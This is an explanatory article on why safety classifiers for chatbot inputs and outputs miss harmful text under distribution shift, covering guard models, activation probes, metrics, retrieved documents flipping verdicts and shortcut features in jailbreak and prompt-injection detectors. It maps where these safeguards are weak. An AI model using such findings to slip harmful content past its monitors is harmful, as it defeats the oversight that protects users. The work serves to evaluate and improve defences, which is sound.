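# How safety classifiers for language-model outputs fail on unfamiliar inputs and rewritten attacks

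## Safety classifiers and how they are validated

A safety classifier is a statistical model that estimates whether a prompt to a language model, or the model's response, is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers as a separate layer of protection because chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them.

Before deployment, developers test a classifier on a sample of text already labeled harmful or harmless. The accuracy they measure holds for text like the sample, but a deployed classifier also receives text unlike it, some of it from people trying to evade the classifier.

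### From a score to an action

The classifier turns a piece of text into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold, and the classifier flags any text whose score passes it. The response to a flag is a separate decision. The software may refuse the request, cut an answer off partway, send the conversation to a slower check, or only log it for a human reviewer.

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Two published procedures prioritize limiting false alarms and do not fix the share of attacks caught in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of classifiers at Anthropic so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose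 the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

A classifier can check the request before the main model answers, or it can check the output. Chatbots display their answers word by word, so an output filter that waits for the finished answer acts after the user has read it. A guard that writes its verdict as text would have to write a new one after every token (a word or piece of a word). *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) instead uses a small linear layer that, at each token, produces a score for everything written so far. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for such streaming filters, which counts a response as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. A long answer therefore offers many chances for a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over a window of neighbouring tokens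 during training so that a whole response is not flagged because of one stray high score.

Some answers look harmful only when read with the question that prompted them. To detect these, Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with its input. It cost about 50% more to run than the pair of separate input and output classifiers it replaced.

Developers chain classifiers to reduce compute. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a first classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a better classifier that uses more. Text flagged at the first stage is checked again rather than refused, so the first stage can have many false alarms. It must have few misses, though, because text it doesn't flag never reaches the second stage.

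### Guard models, prompted models and probes

A guard model is a safety classifier that developers make by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on labelled examples), usually for others to deploy. An early example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it from Llama2-7b, a general language model with seven billion parameters. Its input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line. The score comes from the probability that the model gives to the first word of its answer.

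The original version of Meta's Llama Guard has six categories, and Meta's documentation lists what a text may and may not do under each. Under criminal planning, for example, a text may explain how people commit crimes as long as it is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap. Reasonable labellers could disagree about how much detail is too much.

Inan and colleagues built their training data from opening prompts in a dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They used one of Meta's own models to generate replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and replies. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the guard would learn to judge a text against the list it was given.

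Later guards use far more data. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba trained on over 1.19 million samples, many of them synthetic. It also shows that a guard's strictness depends on the mix of its training data as well as its policy. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples without changing the policy, the guard became more permissive, and borderline test items moved from "unsafe" to "safe".

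Another option is to give a general language model the policy in its prompt and ask for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a conventional classifier, which has to infer the policy from examples that human labellers marked safe or unsafe. A policy-prompted model receives the policy along with the text it judges, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. This approach overlaps with guard models, since Llama Guard also takes a list of categories in its prompt and gpt-oss-safeguard is itself a fine-tuned model. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform it. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first to select what its internal version should examine.

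The cheapest design is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token by one learned list of weights and averages the results into a score. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. A probe needs access to the internals of the model it monitors, so anyone who only buys access to a model over the internet cannot use one.

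### What the metrics measure

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

Unlike all of these measures, AUC (also written AUROC or ROC AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A related measure, AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

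*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares fourteen open guard models and shows how much the cut-off matters. Qwen's guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. If the label counts as safe, the guard's recall is 46.75% and its precision is 89.12%. If it counts as unsafe, recall rises to 83.97%, precision drops to 68.79%, and the guard moves from tenth place to first by recall.

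Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common harmful text is. Precision does, and so do F1 and AUPRC, since precision goes into both. Write p for the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. Then

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates and most flags are false. AUC does not depend on p, so a classifier can have a good AUC and still send reviewers mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 for a detector meant to spot AI agents that an attacker has taken over. With attacks at 2% of traffic and a threshold set to target 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. It was 0.117 against plainly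 benign items alone and 0.039 against harmless items that resemble attacks.

Test sets usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Just over half of the items in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark are unsafe. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, used one test set that was 43.7% harmful and another that was entirely harmful, and found that guards with a broad definition of harm scored well on them. It also cites an earlier measurement on real user traffic, perhaps a few percent of it harmful, where the smallest Qwen guard had a precision of 11.4%. Both results can be right for the data they came from. Anyone quoting a precision figure should state the base rate behind it, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends, and preferably give a range, since operators rarely know the true rate.

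### A million outputs

Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs and 100 of them are harmful. Its output classifier has a false positive rate of 1%, and a recall of 90% on the kind of text its developer tested. Now suppose the harmful outputs change to a kind the classifier was not trained on, and recall falls to 40%, while the harmless outputs stay the same.

| | Familiar harmful text | Unfamiliar harmful text |
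|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total flags | 10,089 | 10,039 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Misses have increased sixfold, but the operator's dashboard counts flags, which have dropped by only 50 from roughly 10,000. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 by chance from one million outputs to the next, so in practice the operator can't distinguish the drop from chance variation.

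Reviewers can't detect the drop in recall just by reading every flagged output. They would find 40 harmful outputs where they used to find 90, but they would also find about 40 if recall had stayed at 90% and the number of harmful outputs had fallen to 44. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look for harmful text among the roughly 990,000 outputs that the classifier passed, where about one in 16,500 is a miss.

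An operator can estimate a classifier's false positive rate from live traffic, because almost all of it is harmless and the flag rate is therefore close to the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they ran their final system on production traffic and reported that it flagged 0.05%. Operators can't estimate recall this way, because live traffic lacks true labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) starts from the same problem with radar detectors, whose error rates in the field nobody can compute without knowing what was really there.

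One partial remedy is a second model that predicts when the safety classifier is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on unseen datasets. The most consistent approach was more accurate at judging the classifier's decisions than always trusting them, by 0.10 to 0.26. The improvement was generally smaller for more accurate classifiers, so it is probably smallest for those a careful developer would deploy.

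### Testing on held-out text

Developers can't measure a classifier's recall on live traffic, so they rely on a test before release. The standard method is to train on part of the labelled data and test on the rest. Testing on separate data matters because a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, without learning anything general. Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of their data to training and one quarter to evaluation.

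A random split makes the test items resemble the training items because both come from the same prompts, reply generator and labellers. Statisticians call such text in-distribution. The test result applies to future text only if that text comes from the same distribution, and a random split cannot be used to check whether it does.

On its own test set, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. It scored 0.847 on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to an open-source chatbot. Unfamiliar text is one possible reason for the drop, but the outside sets also define harm differently, and AUPRC depends on the share of harmful items in a set. Inan and colleagues also tested two commercial tools, which scored even lower on ToxicChat, so the dataset itself probably accounts for part of the gap.

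A stricter design keeps whole sources out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, that change alone lowered one classifier's AUC from 0.997 to 0.912. Kramár and colleagues also made all their test sets differ from the training and validation data, partly to avoid tuning the threshold to the text they would later report results on.

A perfect result on a held-out set puts an upper limit on a classifier's miss rate, but only for text from the same distribution as the test items. Suppose a classifier flags all of 1,000 harmful test items. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent items would be (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. With 1,000 items, 3/n is 0.3%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the classifier misses no more than about 0.3% of harmful text from that distribution.

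The bound on the miss rate assumes that the test items are independent. A thousand items generated from 50 templates may give little more information than 50 independent items, for which the bound is about 6%. The bound is also loose for small categories. Llama Guard's dataset had 96 responses labelled as self-harm. A random quarter of those is about 24, and a perfect score on 24 items is compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%.

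The calculation gives no bound for text from any other distribution. A classifier can miss under 0.3% of harmful text that resembles its test set and 60% of some other kind. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that this is why the users and conditions behind a measurement are part of the claim rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

Harmful text can fall outside the tested distribution by accident or by design. Unfamiliar input is text that is not intended to defeat the classifier but is of a kind that was absent or very rare in its training data. In deliberate rewriting, a person or program changes the form of harmful content so that the classifier passes it but the content remains useful to the reader.

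## Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers validated a classifier on and the data it receives in use. Unfamiliar input and deliberate rewriting both cause it. An attacker can search for the shift that most reduces the classifier's accuracy. Accidental shift takes several forms, and a measurement that remains valid under one can be useless under another.

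P denotes the validation distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Each item consists of a text x and its correct label y, either harmful or harmless. The loss of a classifier h on an item is 1 if its verdict differs from y and 0 otherwise. The classifier's error is its average loss, written R_P(h) on validation data and R_Q(h) in deployment. Developers measure R_P(h) before release, but R_Q(h) is the error that matters to users.

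### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Researchers have used conflicting names for the ways Q can differ from P. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a common set of definitions.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which texts arrive | The correct label of any given text |
| Prior shift | The share of harmful texts | The mix of texts within the harmful class and within the harmless class |
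| Concept shift | The correct label of some texts | Which texts arrive |

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of text x under P and Q. Here p is not the base rate, as it was in the earlier precision formula. Covariate shift means p(y|x) = q(y|x) but p(x) ≠ q(x). Prior shift means p(x|y) = q(x|y) but p(y) ≠ q(y). Concept shift means p(x) = q(x) but p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x).

Prior shift changes precision but not recall or the false positive rate. The classifier that had 0.9% precision on a million chatbot outputs would have 98.9% precision on a test set where half the outputs are harmful. Covariate shift can lower recall, as it did when that chatbot's harmful outputs changed to an unfamiliar kind.

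Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term prior shift for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In safety classification, the text determines the label under a fixed policy, so a rise in the share of harmful text is a special case of covariate shift. The shift is mild if the new harmful texts resemble the old ones.

The texts and the labelling rule can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this kind of shift rare and impossible to solve. For safety classifiers it is probably common, because moving a classifier to a new product often brings new users and a new policy at the same time.

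### Reweighting the validation data

Under covariate shift, a developer can in principle calculate deployment error from validation data. The method multiplies each item's loss by q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common the text is in deployment, and takes the average:

R_Q(h) = E_P[(q(x)/p(x)) × loss].

Averaging under P multiplies each term by p(x), which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves the average under Q. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri) uses this cancellation to show that the weighted estimate is unbiased.

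Suppose a validation set is 90% questions and 10% computer code, and a classifier has an error rate of 2% on the questions and 10% on the code. Its validation error is 2.8%. If deployment traffic is half questions and half code, each question gets a weight of about 0.56 and each code example a weight of 5, and the reweighted error is 6%.

If the traffic is instead 40% questions, 40% code and 20% text in a language missing from the validation set, p(x) is zero for that language. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the weight in this case as infinite, but the validation set has no items to apply it to. Questions and code contribute 4.8 percentage points of error. The new language contributes between 0 and 20 points, so the total error is between 4.8% and 24.8%, and more validation data from the old source would not narrow that range. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant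 Representations* (2019) states that reweighting requires every text that can occur in deployment to have at least some minimum probability, greater than zero, in the source data.

Very rare text is nearly as much of a problem. If the language makes up 0.1% of the validation distribution and 20% of traffic, each item in it gets a weight of 200. A validation set of 1,000 items would contain about one such item, and the classifier's verdict on it would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. Cortes and colleagues had a similar problem when they used weights in training. When the training data was spread only 0.3 times as widely as the target data, the classifier still had close to 50% error after 5,000 training points. Learning succeeded when the ratio was 0.75.

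*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses one remedy, which is to move all the weights closer to one. This makes the estimate steadier but corrects less of the shift. It does not help with text that has no validation examples.

Reweighting is hard to apply to text because few long texts occur twice. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) calls overlap between source and target a very strong assumption when inputs have many dimensions. In practice, an engineer would have to group texts, for example by language or topic, and assume that the classifier's error rate within each group is the same in validation and deployment.

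### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on deployment error instead of an estimate. Without its allowance for sampling error, the bound is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all possible settings of a probe's weights. Deployment error is at most the sum of validation error, a measure of how differently classifiers in H can behave on validation and deployment texts, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H could achieve on both.

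Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of validation texts and some share of deployment texts. The distance d_HΔH(P, Q) is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs in H. Suppose two versions of a guard agree on nearly all validation text but give opposite labels to text in a new language. We can't tell from the validation data which version is right about the new language, and the distance is large if that language is common in deployment.

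Engineers can approximate the distance without labels by training a model to tell validation texts from deployment texts. Higher accuracy indicates a larger distance.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of validation and deployment error that any one classifier in H achieves. It is large if the two settings have conflicting policies, or if the classifiers are too simple to handle both kinds of text. Calculating λ requires labelled deployment text, so an operator without labels has to assume it is small.

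For most safety classifiers, the bound is too loose to be useful. The sampling allowance is 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled texts from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. A linear probe on 1,000 activations has a VC dimension of about 1,000. Even with 100,000 texts from each distribution, the allowance is about 2, which is larger than the maximum possible error of 1.

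The bound also concerns total error, which stays low when harm is rare, even if the classifier misses all of it. On the chatbot with 100 harmful outputs in a million, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.01%. A developer could apply the bound to harmful text alone, where error equals the miss rate. Estimating the distance would then require a sample of harmful deployment text, which operators usually don't have.

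A better algorithm can't remove the need for these conditions in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labelled deployment examples, covariate shift combined with either a small distance or a small λ does not guarantee success. In one example, the inputs are points on a line, and each target point lies between source points. All source points have one label, and all target points have the other. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label. The distance is small because the points are interleaved. Yet the best classifier for the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

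The same paper shows that reweighting can greatly reduce error on one task and greatly increase it on another when the two tasks can't be told apart from the training data. More validation data doesn't replace examining deployment inputs either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a result in which no amount of labelled source data makes up for not having a sample from the target.

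### Four cases

A harmless conversation translated faithfully into a rare language is still harmless. The text has changed but the correct label hasn't, so this is covariate shift. If the validation set contains nothing in that language, reweighting its examples can't correct for the shift. The classifier may still give the right verdict, but its validation score is no evidence that it will.

Gaps in language coverage arise easily. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed the few non-English prompts from their chatbot data while cleaning it for *ToxicChat*. More than 99% of the published dataset is English, and they warn against relying on it for other languages.

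**Harmless retrieved documents.** Many chatbots search for documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Because x is everything the guard receives, adding a harmless document is also covariate shift, even if the user's request stays the same.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested this with 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. For each request, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia. They gave the request with and without the passages to three versions of Llama Guard and to OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as guards. They measured the flip rate, the share of items on which a guard's verdict changed. They compared each request with itself under the same policy, so neither prior shift nor concept shift can explain the flips if adding a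 harmless passage leaves the correct label unchanged.

The passages flipped an average of 10.9% of verdicts on requests, ranging from 3% to 24% across guards. On average, 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by about 7.3 points. To test output checking, She and colleagues had eight models write answers, then showed each guard the same answer with and without the passages in the prompt. An average of 8.4% of verdicts flipped, with a range of 5% to 15%. They labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

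With 1,569 harmless requests, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were mistakes. Most of the others corrected false alarms. Harmless passages therefore seem to push guards towards "safe" whatever the request, which reduces false alarms but makes guards more likely to miss harmful requests.

A single passage caused many flips, and adding more, up to ten, had little further effect. Irrelevant passages lowered the input flip rate for three guards and raised it for the other two. Using a different retrieval program lowered flip rates, but many flips remained. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced input flips for three of the five guards, but increased the share of flips that were mistakes for four of the five. She and colleagues could properly test more reasoning only on the larger gpt-oss model, where it reduced flips by about 0.5 points on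 inputs and 1.5 on outputs. An operator could show the guard only the user's original request, but the guard would then miss anything harmful in the documents.

**Moving a classifier from social media to a chatbot.** People post opinions on social media, but they mostly ask chatbots questions or give them instructions. Lin and colleagues collected 10,166 prompts that users sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in spring 2023, and labelled 7.1% of them toxic. They trained the same small language model on several older toxicity datasets and on their own dataset, ToxicChat. The version trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, found 19.0% of the toxic prompts in the ToxicChat test set, while the version trained on ToxicChat found 68.7%. Among the older datasets, the highest F1 score came from training on abuse directed at conversational agents, which is closer to chatbot use than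 ordinary comments are.

The gap reflects all three kinds of shift, because the datasets differ in their texts, their share of toxic items and what their labellers counted as toxic.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned current guards on seven data sources and held out ToxicChat and a set of prompts from OpenAI. For the four guards they tested on both familiar and held-out sources, F1 on unsafe items fell from 90–91% on the familiar sources to 37–66% on the held-out ones, while accuracy fell only from 88–89% to 81–85%.

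For these scores to be possible, unsafe items must have made up at least 57% of the familiar test set and at most 24% of the held-out one, which is a large prior shift. A guard with 92% recall and a 15% false positive rate has an F1 of 91% when 60% of items are unsafe and 73% when 20% are, even though its ability to recognise harm is unchanged. Prior shift could therefore explain much of the drop, but not all of it. By the same calculation, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter guard had a recall of at least 84% on the familiar sources and at most about 35% on the held-out ones. Differences in the texts, the labels or both must have caused that fall in recall.

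**The same text under a revised policy.** Suppose a classifier reproduces a policy perfectly, and 1% of texts are harmful under it. The company then bans a further 2% of texts. The classifier's error rises from 0 to 2%, and its recall falls from 100% to 33%. The traffic hasn't changed, so this is pure concept shift. Reweighting doesn't detect it, because every weight is 1 and the estimated error stays at zero. The distance in the Ben-David bound is also zero. The increase appears in λ, which is at least 2% because no classifier that sees only the text can match both policies.

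A policy revision is instead covariate shift if the policy is part of the input, as it is for Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. In that case x includes both the policy and the text, so revising the policy creates a new input with its own correct label. The developer still has to test whether the guard applies an unfamiliar policy correctly.

Policies also differ between settings. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains. They note that a category such as privacy violation means different things on social media and in human resources. Moving a guard between those settings changes both the texts it classifies and some of the correct labels.

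### Low scores with other causes

Disputed labels can look like concept shift. A classifier can score lower on a new dataset simply because different people labelled it. Mo and colleagues had three language models label 32,460 items and sent human judges the 12,327 (38%) on which the models disagreed. That figure overstates the disagreement about harmfulness, since the models also had to agree on the categories of harm. To check whether labelling explains a lower score, a developer can mix items from the old and new datasets and have the same people label them all under one written policy.

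If test items leak into the training data, the validation score is too high and performance appears to drop in deployment. A classifier that misses 10% of harmful text but has memorised 30% of the harmful test items will have a measured miss rate of 7%. In use it will miss 10%, even if the traffic matches the validation distribution. Fresh test items from the same source would reveal the leak, because the score would fall even though the distribution hadn't changed. Leakage can also hide real shift. Mo and colleagues kept ToxicChat out of their own fine-tuning, but the guards could have been trained on it earlier, in which case the held-out scores are too high.

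A classifier may also be weak everywhere. On Kang and colleagues' benchmark, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety never reached an F1 above 21% in any of twelve subject areas, and OpenAI's TextMod never exceeded 12%. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5% on cybersecurity but 5.3% on rules from the EU AI Act, a difference that is consistent with a shift in texts or policy. The uniformly low scores of the other two might reflect weak classifiers or policies much narrower than the benchmark's. Distinguishing between these explanations would require their scores on text like their own validation data.

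## Cues that belong to the dataset and not to the harm

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful prompts, all role-plays, and 1,000 harmless prompts, all emails. A classifier that detected only role-play would label every training prompt correctly. It would also score perfectly on a random held-out quarter of the data, because the same pattern holds there. In use, it would flag a student rehearsing a job interview and pass a harmful email. If half of the harmful prompts it received were emails and the rest were role-plays, its recall would be 50%.

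Collecting more text from the same two sources wouldn't help, because "flag role-play" and "flag harm" would flag exactly the same examples. Role-play may also be easier to learn than harm, since a few words at the start of a prompt can identify it. This is covariate shift, with harmless role-play absent from the validation data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. For a safety classifier, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a text harmful, such as role-play in the toy case.

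### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers often build training sets for safety classifiers by combining public datasets, and many of those contain only harmful or only harmless examples. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measures how much this inflates test results. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). After he merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless, so knowing which dataset a prompt came from is enough to label it if it came from one of those eleven.

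Fomin trained activation probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. He tested them with standard cross-validation, which puts some prompts from every dataset in the training set and others in the test set. He also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. It fell by 8.0 points on Google's Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.910, so size alone didn't fix the problem.

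Six of the datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison of two accuracy figures for each. The figures come from different samples of the dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training includes the dataset | Accuracy when training leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
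| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Detection of harmful requests varied just as much. When the test dataset was left out of training, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of 400 requests. The false positive rate on harmless text was 0.4% for one collection of instructions and 17.4% for the Enron emails. Results also depended on the language model. In one set of injections aimed at AI agents, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for all four models, so a developer could not have predicted this variation from them.

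Datasets with only one label don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, the weighted average gap was still 12.5 points. Including a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, would have raised it to 41.1 points.

Leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test, because a similar one may remain in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Because the datasets are fixed, the method also does not measure what happens when an attacker looks for the probe's weak points.

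In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs. All three work at Zenity, so this is not an independent replication. The simplest probe had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation, but the average AUC on left-out datasets was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. All five flagged more than 97% of one set of 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. Several of the attack datasets also involve tool use, so the probes may have treated that format as a sign of attack, as the toy classifier treats role-play.

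### A bad ranking or a bad threshold

A probe can fail on a new dataset because it ranks harmful and harmless items wrongly, or because it ranks them well but scores them all too high or too low for the threshold. Both problems appear in these results. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 for the accuracy figures, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. On BIPIA, using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points.

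Score levels also affect the headline AUC, which pools the scores of 17 probes, each tested on the one dataset left out of its training. A probe whose scores all run high lowers the pooled AUC even if it ranks the examples in its dataset correctly. For one of David and colleagues' designs, the pooled AUC was 0.747, but the average AUC within datasets was 0.844.

This may explain a result that seems to conflict with the 42.8% on HarmBench. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fits a single direction in a model's activations using AdvBench. Without refitting, that direction separates HarmBench requests from harmless prompts with a mean AUC of at least 0.96 across twelve models. A probe could reach that AUC and still miss most of HarmBench at a threshold of 0.5. The two datasets are also similar, since Fomin found that they lie close together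 in activation space.

Adjusting the threshold is not enough, though. David and colleagues reset it for each left-out dataset so that the probe flagged 1% of the harmless items. On seven datasets with both harmful and harmless text, the simplest probe's recall averaged 38.9%, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. An operator could make roughly the same adjustment using live traffic, but the probe would still miss most attacks from an unfamiliar source.

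### Finding features that depend on one dataset

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so Fomin also trained a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This network converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero per token.

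The probe assigns a weight w_j to each feature j. Let w_j^(−i) be its weight when training leaves out dataset i. The feature's coefficient retention is

r_j = min_i [w_j^(−i) / w_j].

For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when training uses all the data. Its weight is 1.9 without the Enron emails, 2.1 without HarmBench and 0.4 without the password attacks. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.2, so its retention is 0.2, and most of its weight depends on the password dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. A negative value means that the feature indicates the opposite label when some dataset is missing.

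By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising on Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who compared only those rates would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack. One of them kept just 3% of its weight when the classifier was trained without the Jayavibhav dataset.

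A feature can have low retention because it tracks a quirk of formatting or because it detects a rare kind of harm. If only one dataset contains attempts to steal passwords, a feature that detects them will lose weight when that dataset is removed, even though such an attempt is a good reason to flag a prompt.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Using the sparse features, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so a probe that would benefit from recognising the dataset could do so. To test whether the safety probe uses this information, he found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset and measured how much of the probe's weight vector lay along them. They accounted for 9.2% of its length, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

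### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

If the shortcuts caused the losses on new datasets, removing them should reduce those losses. Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the sparse probe on Llama, and the probe's average AUC on left-out datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. He suggests that other features carry the same information, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

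The removal was a weak test because most of the shortcut features stayed in the probe. With the same cut-off, about 43% of the 200 features with the largest weights, or roughly 86, count as shortcuts. The result rules out the explanation that a few bad features cause the damage, but it provides little evidence about whether many of them cause it together.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. None came close to closing the gap, though he did not tune them exhaustively.

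| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |
| Train the probe against a second network that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Give prompts from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
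| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset improved accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but reduced it by 34.4 points on a set of tool-use injections. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry information about harm too, and removing them deletes that information as well.

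Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got closer to a causal answer by editing the prompts instead of the probe. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset and got over 98% accuracy on held-out items. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same data, so a high score on these datasets doesn't require understanding harm.

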